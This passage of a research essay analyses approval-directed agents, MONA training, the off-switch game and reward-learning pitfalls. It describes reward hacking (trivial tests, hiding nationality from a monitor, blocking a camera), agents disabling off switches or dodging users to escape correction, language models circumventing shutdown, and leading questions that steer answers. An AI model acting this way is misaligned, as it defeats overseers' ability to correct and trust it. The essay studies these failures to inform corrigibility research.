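The argument shows that the agent will do at least as well when judged by approval, but approval may not be the right standard. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a smoker values smoking only because of a false belief about its harm. An agent might correctly infer that the smoker cares about health, then drop this inference because the smoker would object if the agent acted on it. Whether that is a failure depends on what the smoker would say after a few hours of thought, and on whether that response should take priority.

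Christiano also saw a benefit for designers, who already rely on some standard when they judge one method of inferring goals better than another. He wanted to give the agent that standard so that the agent could improve the method. He doubted that anyone would soon find the right way to infer the goals of people who reason imperfectly, and was unsure that one existed.

### What the designers can leave open

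A machine with the wrong goal may never correct the mistake on its own. Christiano thought the same could be true of a bad prior or a bad theory of how to make decisions. An approval-directed agent commits its designers to much less. In a situation nobody foresaw, it does what the overseer would most approve of there, and it can change its own reasoning, or even its overseer, if he would approve. (Whether it would really accept correction is a further question.)

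Oesterheld used Newcomb's problem to examine what this means for decision theory. A predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. A second box always contains $1,000, and the agent may take both. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about what is in the closed box, so the expected value is $900,000 for taking only that box and $101,000 for taking both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the closed box and the second box always adds $1,000.

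In Newcomb's problem, an overseer who uses evidential decision theory and rates the choice without seeing the money will give taking one box the higher rating. An agent that follows causal decision theory will then take one box, because its choice causes the rating. If the overseer instead sees the money and rates the agent by the amount, the agent follows its own theory and takes both boxes. The overseer can therefore settle such questions for the agent only if he rates actions without looking at their results. Oesterheld reports that Christiano considered this essential to the proposal.

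Christiano also expected design mistakes to do less harm. If Hugh felt apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur would behave listlessly and someone would soon notice. By contrast, a machine with a slightly wrong goal could have reason to work against its users and hide the problem.

In a later post on Arbital, Christiano extended this argument to what he called act-based agents. The term covers approval-directed agents, agents that do what the user would tell them to do, and agents that do what the user would prefer them to do. All three serve the user's short-term preferences about how to proceed. In chess, for example, a user may have preferences about the next move, the result of the game, and the fulfilling life that winning might contribute to. An act-based agent serves preferences like the first. Christiano admitted that he couldn't say exactly what makes a preference narrow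 enough to count.

An agent needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. Christiano compares the right interpretation of a person's preferences to the centre of a massive crater. The designers only have to get the agent somewhere inside the crater, because from there it will do things like consult the user and avoid manipulation, which lead it towards the centre over time.

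*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* supports part of this case. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish objectives that score outcomes from objectives that score actions directly, as when a machine learns to imitate people. They prove that under certain conditions, a very capable agent with a fixed objective that scores outcomes causes a catastrophe unless its designers have supplied an enormous amount of information about what they want. The designers need to describe a long list of safe outcomes, because the agent may be unable to bring about any given one. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that the list might run to millions or billions of outcomes.

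Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. They relax this by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement can remain just as large. The theorem also requires the designers to fix the objective in advance. An assistance-game agent keeps learning about the reward as it acts, which they list as a possible way to reduce the danger. Their result therefore favours approval-directed agents over machines with a fixed goal, but is much less informative about how approval-directed agents compare with assistance-game agents.

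### The limit set by the overseer

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so its decisions are no better than the weaker of the two could make. Even if Arthur plays chess far better than Hugh, it will choose the moves Hugh thinks are good. Marklund and colleagues point out that this limit matters because a designer can reward a machine for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but only by scoring the outcome.

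Christiano replied that the hypothetical Hugh is much more capable than the real one. He can think about a decision for longer than would ever be practical, with the help of powerful computers and many assistants. He can also judge very small steps. In chess, he might rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore, rather than its final move. If Arthur makes billions of these choices each second and Hugh could judge each one well, the system could play far better than Hugh.

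Christiano put most hope in bootstrapping, in which an approval-directed agent helps Hugh oversee a more capable successor, which can then help with the next. At each stage, Hugh and the existing agent together must be able to evaluate what the new agent does. Christiano thought it would be fine if people took days to understand a decision that the machine made in seconds, or delegated the work to others they trusted.

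If this process works, the overseer's ability rises along with the agent's, and the limit matters less. But a team that misjudges one agent may also misjudge the successors it helps evaluate. Christiano said he was cautiously optimistic that approval-directed agents could be as useful as goal-directed ones without requiring an extremely powerful overseer.

### Training on approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to maximise its immediate reward plus all the later reward it can expect. Their method replaces the later reward with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be:

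ordinary training: immediate reward + expected later reward

MONA: immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of future usefulness

The agent can still learn plans that take many steps, but only if the overseer understands why each step is useful. Unlike Arthur, it learns from ratings that the overseer gives during training. In the experiments, the overseer was usually another program.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its tests earned a reward for being correct, but not for being thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests so simple that bad code passed them. With MONA, it earned a lower reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications, without mentioning nationality, and then decided on them from its summaries.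 With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of a summary, and a monitoring program missed it. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

Both methods used the same ratings for these models, so the improvement came from how MONA used them. The improvement disappeared in a version of the loan experiment where approval depended on results. In that version, the researchers had a fixed copy of a model make the loan decision and used the outcome as the rating of the summary. The trained model again began to encode nationality.

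An agent trained with MONA is still limited by its overseer's judgment. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. A MONA agent would have had great difficulty learning the move, because no human overseer would have predicted its value. MONA also cannot prevent a bad action that earns a high rating in a single step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, credits Christiano with the idea of approval feedback and notes that a highly powerful agent could still exploit it.

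*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studies what happens when a program has to learn to predict approval. The task is to push one box into a hole, but the agent can block a camera and score twice. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time. With exact approval ratings, it never cheated and did what the designers intended 99.9 per cent of the time. When Heath replaced the exact ratings with a learned estimate, the agent in the best run still never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

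This is roughly the failure Christiano predicted, in which poor ratings produce an agent that achieves little. But Heath's agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath attributes the result to too little training. With more training, the agent might have done the task properly, or found a way to cheat that the learned ratings missed.

### Searching for the highest rating

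Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, thought the forecasts themselves could go catastrophically wrong. As Christiano reports the objection on Arbital, a system that learns to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, while using a notion of utility that differs from theirs. If killing the user maximised this utility, the system would forecast a high rating for doing so.

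Christiano was unconvinced. The forecast would plainly be false, so he thought the question was how hard it would be for the system to notice that it was false, or at least doubtful. The forecast looks comically bad to a human. He considered that this might be only because humans are good at predicting humans, but he still thought it pretty easy to predict that people won't generally endorse actions that leave them dead.

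Doubt alone can do much to prevent drastic actions. Suppose a drastic action would get a rating of 1 if Yudkowsky's generalisation were true and 0 if it were false, while an ordinary helpful action would get 0.8 either way. The agent takes the drastic action only if it is more than 80 per cent sure of the generalisation. But ratings of ordinary actions may not create this doubt, because the generalisation can fit them perfectly. The disagreement is then about which generalisations a learning system will favour before it has seen ratings of drastic actions.

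Ryan Carey, in a comment on the same post, accepted that Christiano's argument holds for agents that choose among the kinds of action people usually take. He thought that an agent searching for the highest rating could still cause a catastrophe, because the search can lead to extreme actions that nobody foresaw. For example, suppose the forecasts wrongly give a near-perfect rating to one disastrous action in every million. An agent that considers ten actions has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming across one. An agent that considers ten million will come across about ten, and since it picks the action with the highest forecast, it will probably choose one of them.

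Carey mentions quantilizing as an alternative. A quantilizer picks at random from the top few per cent of actions, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains. If it picked from the top 1 per cent of ordinary actions in this example, its chance of choosing a disaster would be at most 1 in 10,000, but it would usually miss the best action.

Another possible answer, from Christiano's original essay, is that Arthur could also use predicted approval to make its internal decisions, including what to think about and which actions to consider. Hugh would presumably disapprove of a search for actions that he would misjudge, so Arthur would not search for them. Arthur can't choose every step this way, since predicting Hugh's approval itself takes computation. At the lowest level, Arthur follows its program, as a machine with goals also does. Christiano thought the most important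 open question was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent agent this way, without goal-directed behaviour inside it.

He wanted agents to learn caution in general from human judgement. In another Arbital discussion, which mentions the task of painting all cars pink, he said he would like a person to reject plans with huge side effects so that the agent learns to avoid them. The person he was answering expected such lessons to be hard to learn and wanted researchers to solve the problems themselves. Carey's point makes this approach harder, because a powerful search can find actions unlike any a person has accepted or rejected.

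### Ratings that nobody gives

An approval-directed agent acts on forecasts of human responses and can do without a hidden reward. This seems to fit de Finetti's view of probability, except that he allowed probabilities only for events that someone could verify. While Hugh is on the beach, he never gives the ratings that Arthur predicts, so no one can check those predictions against them.

De Finetti interpreted the probability of one event given another as the price of a bet that both sides cancel if the second event doesn't happen. Someone can therefore bet that Hugh will rate an action above 0.8, and cancel the bet if he doesn't rate it. The version of Arthur that learns from examples makes forecasts of this form.

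Christiano also recommended that in high-stakes settings, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him directly, even when Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. Christiano intended this to ensure that Arthur would seek guidance when it was wrong about Hugh's wishes. The consultations would also show whether some of Arthur's predictions about Hugh were correct.

If Hugh rates only the cases that Arthur finds difficult, the designers may learn little about the rest. If they choose cases at random, they have good reason to judge the rated and unrated cases exchangeable, and can use the sample to estimate how accurate Arthur's forecasts are overall.

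Random checks are much better at measuring ordinary accuracy than at finding rare disasters. Suppose Arthur makes 10,000 decisions a day and the designers choose 20 at random for three hours of thought each, which takes 60 hours of human work a day. If one decision in 10,000 is a disaster to which Arthur wrongly gives a high forecast, the checks have a 0.2 per cent chance of including it on any day. Over a year, the chance that they include at least one such decision is about 52 per cent.

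Some forecasts can't be checked. The plain-language question applies only if Hugh understands the situation, so if he could never understand it, both sides would always cancel the bet. Forecasts about a Hugh with unlimited time and many assistants are nearly as hard to settle, because nobody can provide those conditions.

Christiano preferred a few hours of thought for a different reason. He feared that someone who thought for a very long time might care less about the real world or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. A few hours at a desk under normal conditions should change him less. Designers can also arrange those conditions, so the resulting rating is much closer to an observation than Lewis's response under the fullest possible acquaintance, and de Finetti could probably have accepted it.

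However, a short period of thought may not correct Hugh's mistakes, as in the version of case B where the agent asks when it should act. More time and help could remove some of those mistakes, but the designers could then check fewer of the ratings the agent relies on.

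## Whether the agent still accepts correction

Designers sometimes miss faults in a machine. An off switch lets a person stop the machine when a fault appears, but only if the machine leaves the switch alone. As Russell has pointed out, a machine with a fixed goal may have a reason to disable its off switch, since the machine can't achieve the goal once it has been turned off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved that an agent unsure of what the person wants would let the person decide whether to switch it off, provided the person makes no mistakes. The result depends on how the agent relates the person's response to the value of its planned action.

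### The incentive to wait

The agent is considering an act but doesn't know U, the act's value to the person. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the act and wait. The person then either allows the act, which yields U, or switches the agent off, which yields 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an act worth U. The agent's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus that of its best alternative:

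Δ = E[ π(U) · U ] − max( E[U], 0 )

A person who never errs allows every act worth 0 or more and stops the rest. An agent that waits for this person's decision avoids all the harmful cases it would risk by acting at once, and keeps all the good cases it would lose by switching off. Its incentive to wait is never negative, and is positive whenever the agent thinks the act might be good but might also be harmful.

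Suppose the act is worth +2 with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3. Acting at once yields 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. Waiting yields 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, because the person would prevent the act if it were harmful. The incentive to wait is therefore 0.9, which equals the expected harm prevented, 0.3 × 3.

The result changes if the agent thinks the switch is triggered by something unrelated to the act's value, such as lightning. If the agent still expects to go ahead with probability 0.7, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Acting at once is worth 0.5, so the agent does better to disable the switch and act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this version with an earlier model by Soares and co-authors (2015), who could at best make an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

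### More than a forecast of the response

In both versions, the agent forecasts a 70 per cent chance that the person will allow the act, so the forecast alone cannot explain why the agent waits in one version but not in the other.

On the predictive reading, the value of the act also has to correspond to something observable. Suppose that a year later the person would be glad of an act worth +2 and would regret one worth −3. The agents then make the same forecast of the response and the same forecast of the later verdict, but they disagree about how the two are correlated.

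| Response now, and later verdict if the act goes ahead | Response follows value | Response unrelated to value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allows it, glad | 70% | 49% |
| Allows it, regrets it | 0% | 21% |
| Stops it, would be glad | 0% | 21% |
| Stops it, would regret it | 30% | 9% |
| Value of waiting | 1.40 | 0.35 |

A follower of de Finetti can therefore derive the off-switch result from a joint forecast. If similar choices come up often, someone can also test the value of acting at once and the value of waiting by having the agent do each on randomly chosen occasions. But this treats the human's later verdict as the measure of value, which critics of the predictive reading say no forecast can justify.

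If its overseer knows what the act is worth and trusts his own answers, an approval-directed agent would ask before acting in both versions. Whatever it thinks of his answers, it predicts that he will rate asking at 1.4 and acting at once at 0.5.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the person gives the wrong response with probability ε, regardless of what the act is worth. Waiting then yields 1.4(1 − ε) − 0.9ε, or 1.4 − 2.3ε, which falls to 0.5 when ε is about 0.39. An assistance-game agent should therefore stop waiting for someone who errs more than about 39 per cent of the time.

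People usually err less when more is at stake, and the noisy-choice formula reflects this. With β = 1, the person wrongly stops the good act 12 per cent of the time but wrongly allows the harmful one only 5 per cent, so waiting has an expected value of 1.19. Waiting no longer has an advantage when β falls to about 0.18, where the two error rates are about 41 and 37 per cent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for an agent whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

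Δ = σ² · E[ π′(U) ] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the person becomes more willing to allow the act as its value rises, and a correction is any response that overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because corrections carry information, and it grows with the agent's uncertainty and the person's sensitivity to value. The second term is what the agent would lose if corrections came at random.

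In one example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler's decisions are poor evidence about safety. Designers can't solve the problem by making every agent very unsure. An agent with more doubt than the evidence warrants is more willing to wait, but it proposes worse actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

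### The delivery robot

The off-switch result also assumes that the agent will judge its later actions by what it has learned by then. Christiano showed on Arbital how a natural way of programming a robot breaks this assumption. The robot is delivering an item and assigns a 60 per cent probability to its user wanting the item at home and 40 per cent to the office. A correct delivery is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and the user will say so if the robot is heading for the wrong place.

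Suppose the robot finds the reward function that best explains the user's behaviour so far and maximises that. Its current best guess is that a delivery to the home has a reward of 1 and a delivery to the office has a reward of 0. If it passes the restaurant, there is a 40 per cent chance that the user will send it to the office, so its expected reward is only 0.6. It would therefore take a detour that reduced its reward by up to 0.4 to avoid the user.

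Averaging over the two reward functions does not help if the robot keeps their weights fixed. Home is then worth 0.6 and the office 0.4. Avoiding the user yields 0.6, and passing the restaurant yields 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The robot still prefers the detour as long as taking it lowers its reward by less than 0.08.

Christiano proposed two remedies and thought that designers need at least one of them. One, which he credits to Daniel Dewey, is to define the robot's reward by all the evidence it will ever have. What the user wants then becomes an ordinary question of fact, and the user's words are evidence about it. Passing the restaurant is worth 1 and avoiding it 0.6, so the robot would take a detour to meet the user if it lost no more than 0.4 of reward by doing so. An agent in an assistance game reasons this way. Christiano found this remedy more intuitively attractive than the other,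 but much harder to apply when the robot can't calculate its posterior.

Alternatively, the robot could learn what the user thinks about how it behaves. If asked whether the robot should dodge him to escape correction, the user would predictably say no, and the robot can learn this the same way it learns where he wants his parcels. Approval-directed agents and agents that imitate their users both work like this. Christiano pointed out that the robot is then no longer learning human values as such, since people have no fundamental interest in a robot's procedures. It is learning something more like a set of robust instructions. Christiano called this approach less principled but easy to adapt to machines with limited memory and approximate reasoning.

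### Asking when the answer is predictable

The remedies differ most when the robot already knows what the user will say. Suppose new evidence makes it 99 per cent sure that the item should go home. A robot that defines its reward by all the evidence expects 1 if it passes the restaurant and 0.99 if it doesn't. If passing the restaurant reduces its reward by 0.02, it takes the other route. Once it is certain, meeting the user adds nothing to its expected reward, so it avoids the user if the meeting reduces its reward at all and is indifferent otherwise. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that an agent with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person, if communicating reduces its reward.

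An approval-directed robot forecasts the user's answer separately from his rating. Suppose he likes to have the last word and would rate the route past the restaurant 0.9 and the evasive route 0.3. The robot can be certain that he will say "home" and still go past the restaurant, because he would approve of being given the chance to object. It no longer has to be uncertain about his answer to defer to him.

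Whether the robot interrupts the user depends on his wishes. A user who hates interruptions would rate the direct route higher, so the robot would not disturb his lunch. That seems right for parcels, but it means approval preserves only as much oversight as the overseer wants, or as the robot forecasts he wants.

A well-known impossibility result also doesn't apply to agents with preferences about procedure. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what would happen if the button stayed unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad observes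 that some natural responses to the theorem reject this assumption. The approval-directed robot violates it, because the robot expects different ratings for two successful deliveries if it dodged the user in only one of them. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the robot will interfere, although a large enough benefit could still outweigh the overseer's dislike of interference.

Benavoli and colleagues would prevent the agent from trading compliance for finished tasks by giving it two utilities in strict order. The agent compares actions first by whether they comply with the person's instruction about shutdown, and considers the task only to break ties. A fixed bonus for compliance would not be enough. If compliance were worth 100 and each finished task were worth 1, the agent would evade shutdown to finish 101 tasks.

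They doubt that an agent could reliably learn this priority from examples. If the data do not record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, the agent learns only whether people preferred shutdown more often than not, and applies that everywhere. So they suggest building the priority in. A strict priority suits shutdown because the instruction is clear. Giving "do not kill" the same priority might stop the agent from driving at all, since every trip carries some risk of killing someone.

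Tests on language models suggest that instructions about shutdown affect behaviour, though unevenly. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and co-authors gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt also included an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions. The tasks were also harmless, so the results provide little evidence about cases where a shutdown would matter most.

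### Fully updated deference

An assistance-game agent defers because the person knows something it does not. Critics object that the agent could learn this by watching the person and would then have no reason to defer, a problem they call fully updated deference.

For the act worth +2 or −3, the agent's incentive to wait for a person's decision shrinks as it becomes more confident that the act is good. If the agent thinks the act is good with probability q, and q is at least 0.6, its incentive to wait for a person who never errs is 3 × (1 − q). If the person sometimes errs, the agent gains nothing by waiting once the error rate reaches 3 × (1 − q)/(3 − q).

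| Probability that the act is good | Incentive to wait if the person never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.003 | 0.15% |

An agent that foresees this may have a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still unsure. If it stays on, it can finish learning and then pursue what the person wants more effectively than the person could alone.

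The main reply is that an agent which has learned what the person wants needs no correction. If its prior gave the true reward some probability and its response model is accurate, its refusal to shut down would be good for the person. On this view, the danger comes from a wrong prior or response model, not from updating. The critics can accept that and still object, because they wanted an off switch to protect against those errors. A fully updated agent can also be confident and wrong, because no amount of observation can distinguish some wants from some mistakes.

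*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) calculates how much harm such an error can do. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) An agent chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value it has and advises the agent. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the agent counts the −50 as +54. An agent with this error takes the risky act whatever the person says. The error therefore leads to the −50 outcome in 5 per cent of games, which lowers the average value of a game by 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value however good the advice is.

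An off switch makes no difference if the agent may decide whether to obey it, because the faulty agent is sure that continuing is better. If programmers hard-code obedience, the person can recommend the safe act and press the switch if the agent starts on the risky one. The game is then worth 0.9. The danger returns if the agent can find a way to take the risky act that bypasses the switch.

Rewarding the agent for shutting down does not solve this either. If the reward is large, even a working agent shuts itself down. If the reward equals what the agent would otherwise have earned, a faulty agent still avoids the switch whenever doing so gains it even slightly more. Carey concludes that the proofs of deference apply only if the agent has the correct posterior, and that designers should prefer safeguards with weaker requirements, such as one small, thoroughly checked module. *Corrigibility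 Transformation* (2025) similarly objects that the off-switch result covers only agents that already try to maximise the person's utility, and that building such an agent is a difficult open problem. The paper instead offers a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts changes to that goal.

Such bugs can also affect approval-directed agents. If a programmer made the same sign error in the part that forecasts ratings, the agent would look for the actions its overseer would dislike most, which might well include bypassing him.

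### Learning and deferring

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the comparison depends on strong unstated assumptions. The theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse information because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should give some probability to updating wrongly. It can then be rational for the agent to turn down free information.

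Even if Good's assumptions hold, an agent that values learning may not defer. Neth adapts an example of Russell's in which a robot must decide whether to book a hotel for Alice. The robot thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But she might mishear the question, lie or deceive herself. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the robot should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

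As in case B, where the person might be persistently mistaken, asking can do harm only because the robot has to obey. If it could overrule her, asking would never do harm, but at an error rate of 2 per cent it would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth concludes that the prior matters again. Designers turned to uncertain rewards because they could not write down the right reward function, but whether the robot defers now depends on a prior that may be just as hard to get right.

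In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed that longer games bring further problems. In their example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the agent has two possible acts. It proposes one, and the person tells it to shut off. The agent learns that this act is bad, but the other might be good and 99 rounds remain, so it stays on and proposes the other. Freedman and Gleave can repair this by letting the person also answer "wait", because "shut off" then implies that neither act is worthwhile.

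Long plans are also harder for people to judge, which makes mistakes more likely. The agent could ask about one small step at a time, but a household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be useless. If asking carries a penalty, the best agent skips some questions. Freedman and Gleave note that their disobedient agents mostly pause or gather information, and seldom carry out the act the person has just rejected. They suggest treating acceptance of correction as a matter of degree.

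### When the agent knows things the person does not

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that an agent may bypass even a perfectly rational person. In their example, an agent writes code to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

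| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, a person with the old version can't tell which code the agent is proposing and refuses, because running it would be worth −1 on average. A person with the new version agrees. The expected payoff of always asking is 1. It rises to 7/4 if the agent runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. Even if the agent forecasts every refusal correctly, it bypasses the person because it knows that some refusals would be mistaken, through no fault of the person's.

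Giving the person more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the agent always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person knows the full number, the agent does best by asking about one kind of code and running the other without asking, which raises the expected payoff from 1 to 4/3. Asking tells the person which kind of code the agent has, but the same pattern appears when the person ignores this signal.

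An agent that can tell the person everything it has seen can always defer without loss. If it can send only limited messages, letting it say more sometimes makes it defer less. In these games, the agent that defers less serves the person better, at least by the model's payoffs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that accepting correction and doing good are independent in general, so an agent can do either without the other.

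### Incomplete preferences and one-round assistance

The results so far assume that the person can rank every pair of options. A person forced to choose between options they cannot compare seems to the agent to make mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues show that an agent with no uncertainty never defers to someone who seems to make mistakes, so it will bypass such a person even if they are perfectly rational.

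Their remedy is to let people answer that they cannot compare the options, and to have the agent learn several utilities instead of one. Deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, meaning that no alternative is better by every utility. This guarantee is weaker than the original one, under which deferring was the single best move. Acting immediately may be neither better nor worse than deferring, and they then leave the agent undecided. They expect the agent to defer more often in practice, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one and leave it less certain.

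Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider an agent that fails to accept correction because it misreads the person's actions. In their block-building game, a side move fits both shapes. If the agent assumes the person acts as though working alone, it can end up building the wrong shape whatever the person does.

Changing the response model restores the person's control. The agent now assumes that the person chooses moves with a simpler agent in mind, one that takes moves at face value and occasionally makes mistakes. That simpler agent is slightly more likely to follow a side move with another side move than to follow an upward move with another upward move. Someone who wants the second shape, which needs one move of each kind, therefore does slightly better by starting with the upward move. A perfectly rational person will act on even a tiny advantage, so starting with a side move can only mean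 that the person wants the first shape. The agent becomes certain of this after that one move, even if it initially gave the first shape a probability of 1 per cent.

Real people may not notice such a small advantage. When the simpler agent rarely makes mistakes, the advantage shrinks exponentially, and the person has to be exponentially more rational for the signal to stay clear. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this response model makes the agent more responsive and so gives the person more control, whether or not the model is accurate. But the agent can make more mistakes when the person isn't signalling. Suppose the first shape has a probability of 1 per cent and the person works as though alone. An agent that takes moves at face value builds the wrong shape 1 per cent of the time, while one that reads every side move as a signal gets it wrong about half the time, because about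 half of the people who want the second shape start with a side move.

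## Whether the agent gains by changing the responses it predicts

An agent that accepts every correction can still affect which corrections people give it. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on whether its reward is a fact it discovers or a summary of responses people have not yet given.

The drinks agent illustrates the difference. As before, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the person wanting tea, and a person asked a neutral question names the drink they want nine times in ten. Suppose the agent could instead ask a leading question, such as "You'd like tea, wouldn't you?", to which everyone answers "tea". Suppose also that it makes good tea and mediocre coffee, so serving the right drink is worth 1 if it is tea and 0.5 if it is coffee. Serving the wrong drink is worth 0.

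| What makes a drink the right one | Neutral question | Leading question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person wants it | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| The person asks for it | 0.79 | 1.00 |

If the right drink is the one the person wants, the agent learns nothing from the leading question, so after asking it the agent would serve tea and expect a reward of 0.6. The neutral question is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.72, so the agent asks that one. If the right drink is whichever one the person asks for, the neutral question is worth 0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79. The leading question guarantees a request for tea and is therefore worth 1, so the agent asks it instead. The agent makes the same forecasts of the answers in both cases.

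### Learning that the agent cannot steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function while already acting on it. They define a learning process as a rule that gives each reward function a probability once the agent's history of actions and observations is complete. A process is uninfluenceable if the history matters only as evidence about the environment:

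P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | history), with the sum running over every possible environment μ.

The agent can learn which environment μ it is in, but it can't change P(R | μ), the probability of a reward function R given that environment. Learning in an assistance game has this form because the value of θ drawn at the start fixes the reward.

A process has the weaker property of being unriggable if, from any point in the history, the agent expects to end up with the same reward function whichever policy it follows. This expected reward function is the average of the candidates, weighted by their final probabilities and then averaged over the histories the policy might produce. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent can't expect evidence about a fixed fact to shift its beliefs in a chosen direction.

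In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, a child decides whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent. That parent's answer becomes the child's reward function. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child gets a reward of 10 after hearing "banker" and 1 after hearing "doctor". The kind of learning involved depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning is |
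| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| The answers are independent, and each is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the right career is already a fact about the world, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. If the child knows that they disagree, choosing which parent to ask means choosing a career, so the child asks the mother to get the reward of 10.

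If the parents' answers are independent, the child can't expect to gain by choosing which parent to ask, but the answer still doesn't reveal a fact about which career is right. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". The child would become certain that banking is right after asking the mother, or that medicine is right after asking the father. If the answer revealed a fact about that world, both careers would have to be the right one.

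Armstrong and colleagues use chess to show that this kind of influence can do harm. A coin toss decides which side an agent will play, and the agent normally wants that side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse its goal so that it will want the other side to win. Either way, it has an even chance of ending up wanting White to win, so the process is unriggable. Yet the agent gains by reversing its goal, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one. In an unriggable process, the agent can't change the average reward function, but it can still change which reward function goes with which situation.

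### A theorem and its limits

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly with a larger set of environments, that gives the same probability of every observation and the same expected reward function after every history. An agent's choices depend only on those two things, so it would behave identically under either process.

When the parents' answers are independent, the equivalent facts look odd. If both parents would say "banker", the true reward is 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward. If both would say "doctor", the two weights are swapped. If they would disagree, the true reward is half of each. A child who hears "banker" from the mother still doesn't know what the father would say, so the child averages the rule for two "banker" answers with the rule for disagreement, which gives exactly the banker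 reward.

The theorem offers designers limited reassurance, because the chess agent has an uninfluenceable counterpart that also deliberately loses the game. Making the reward a fact about the environment stops the agent from changing the reward, but designers still have to choose a sensible fact.

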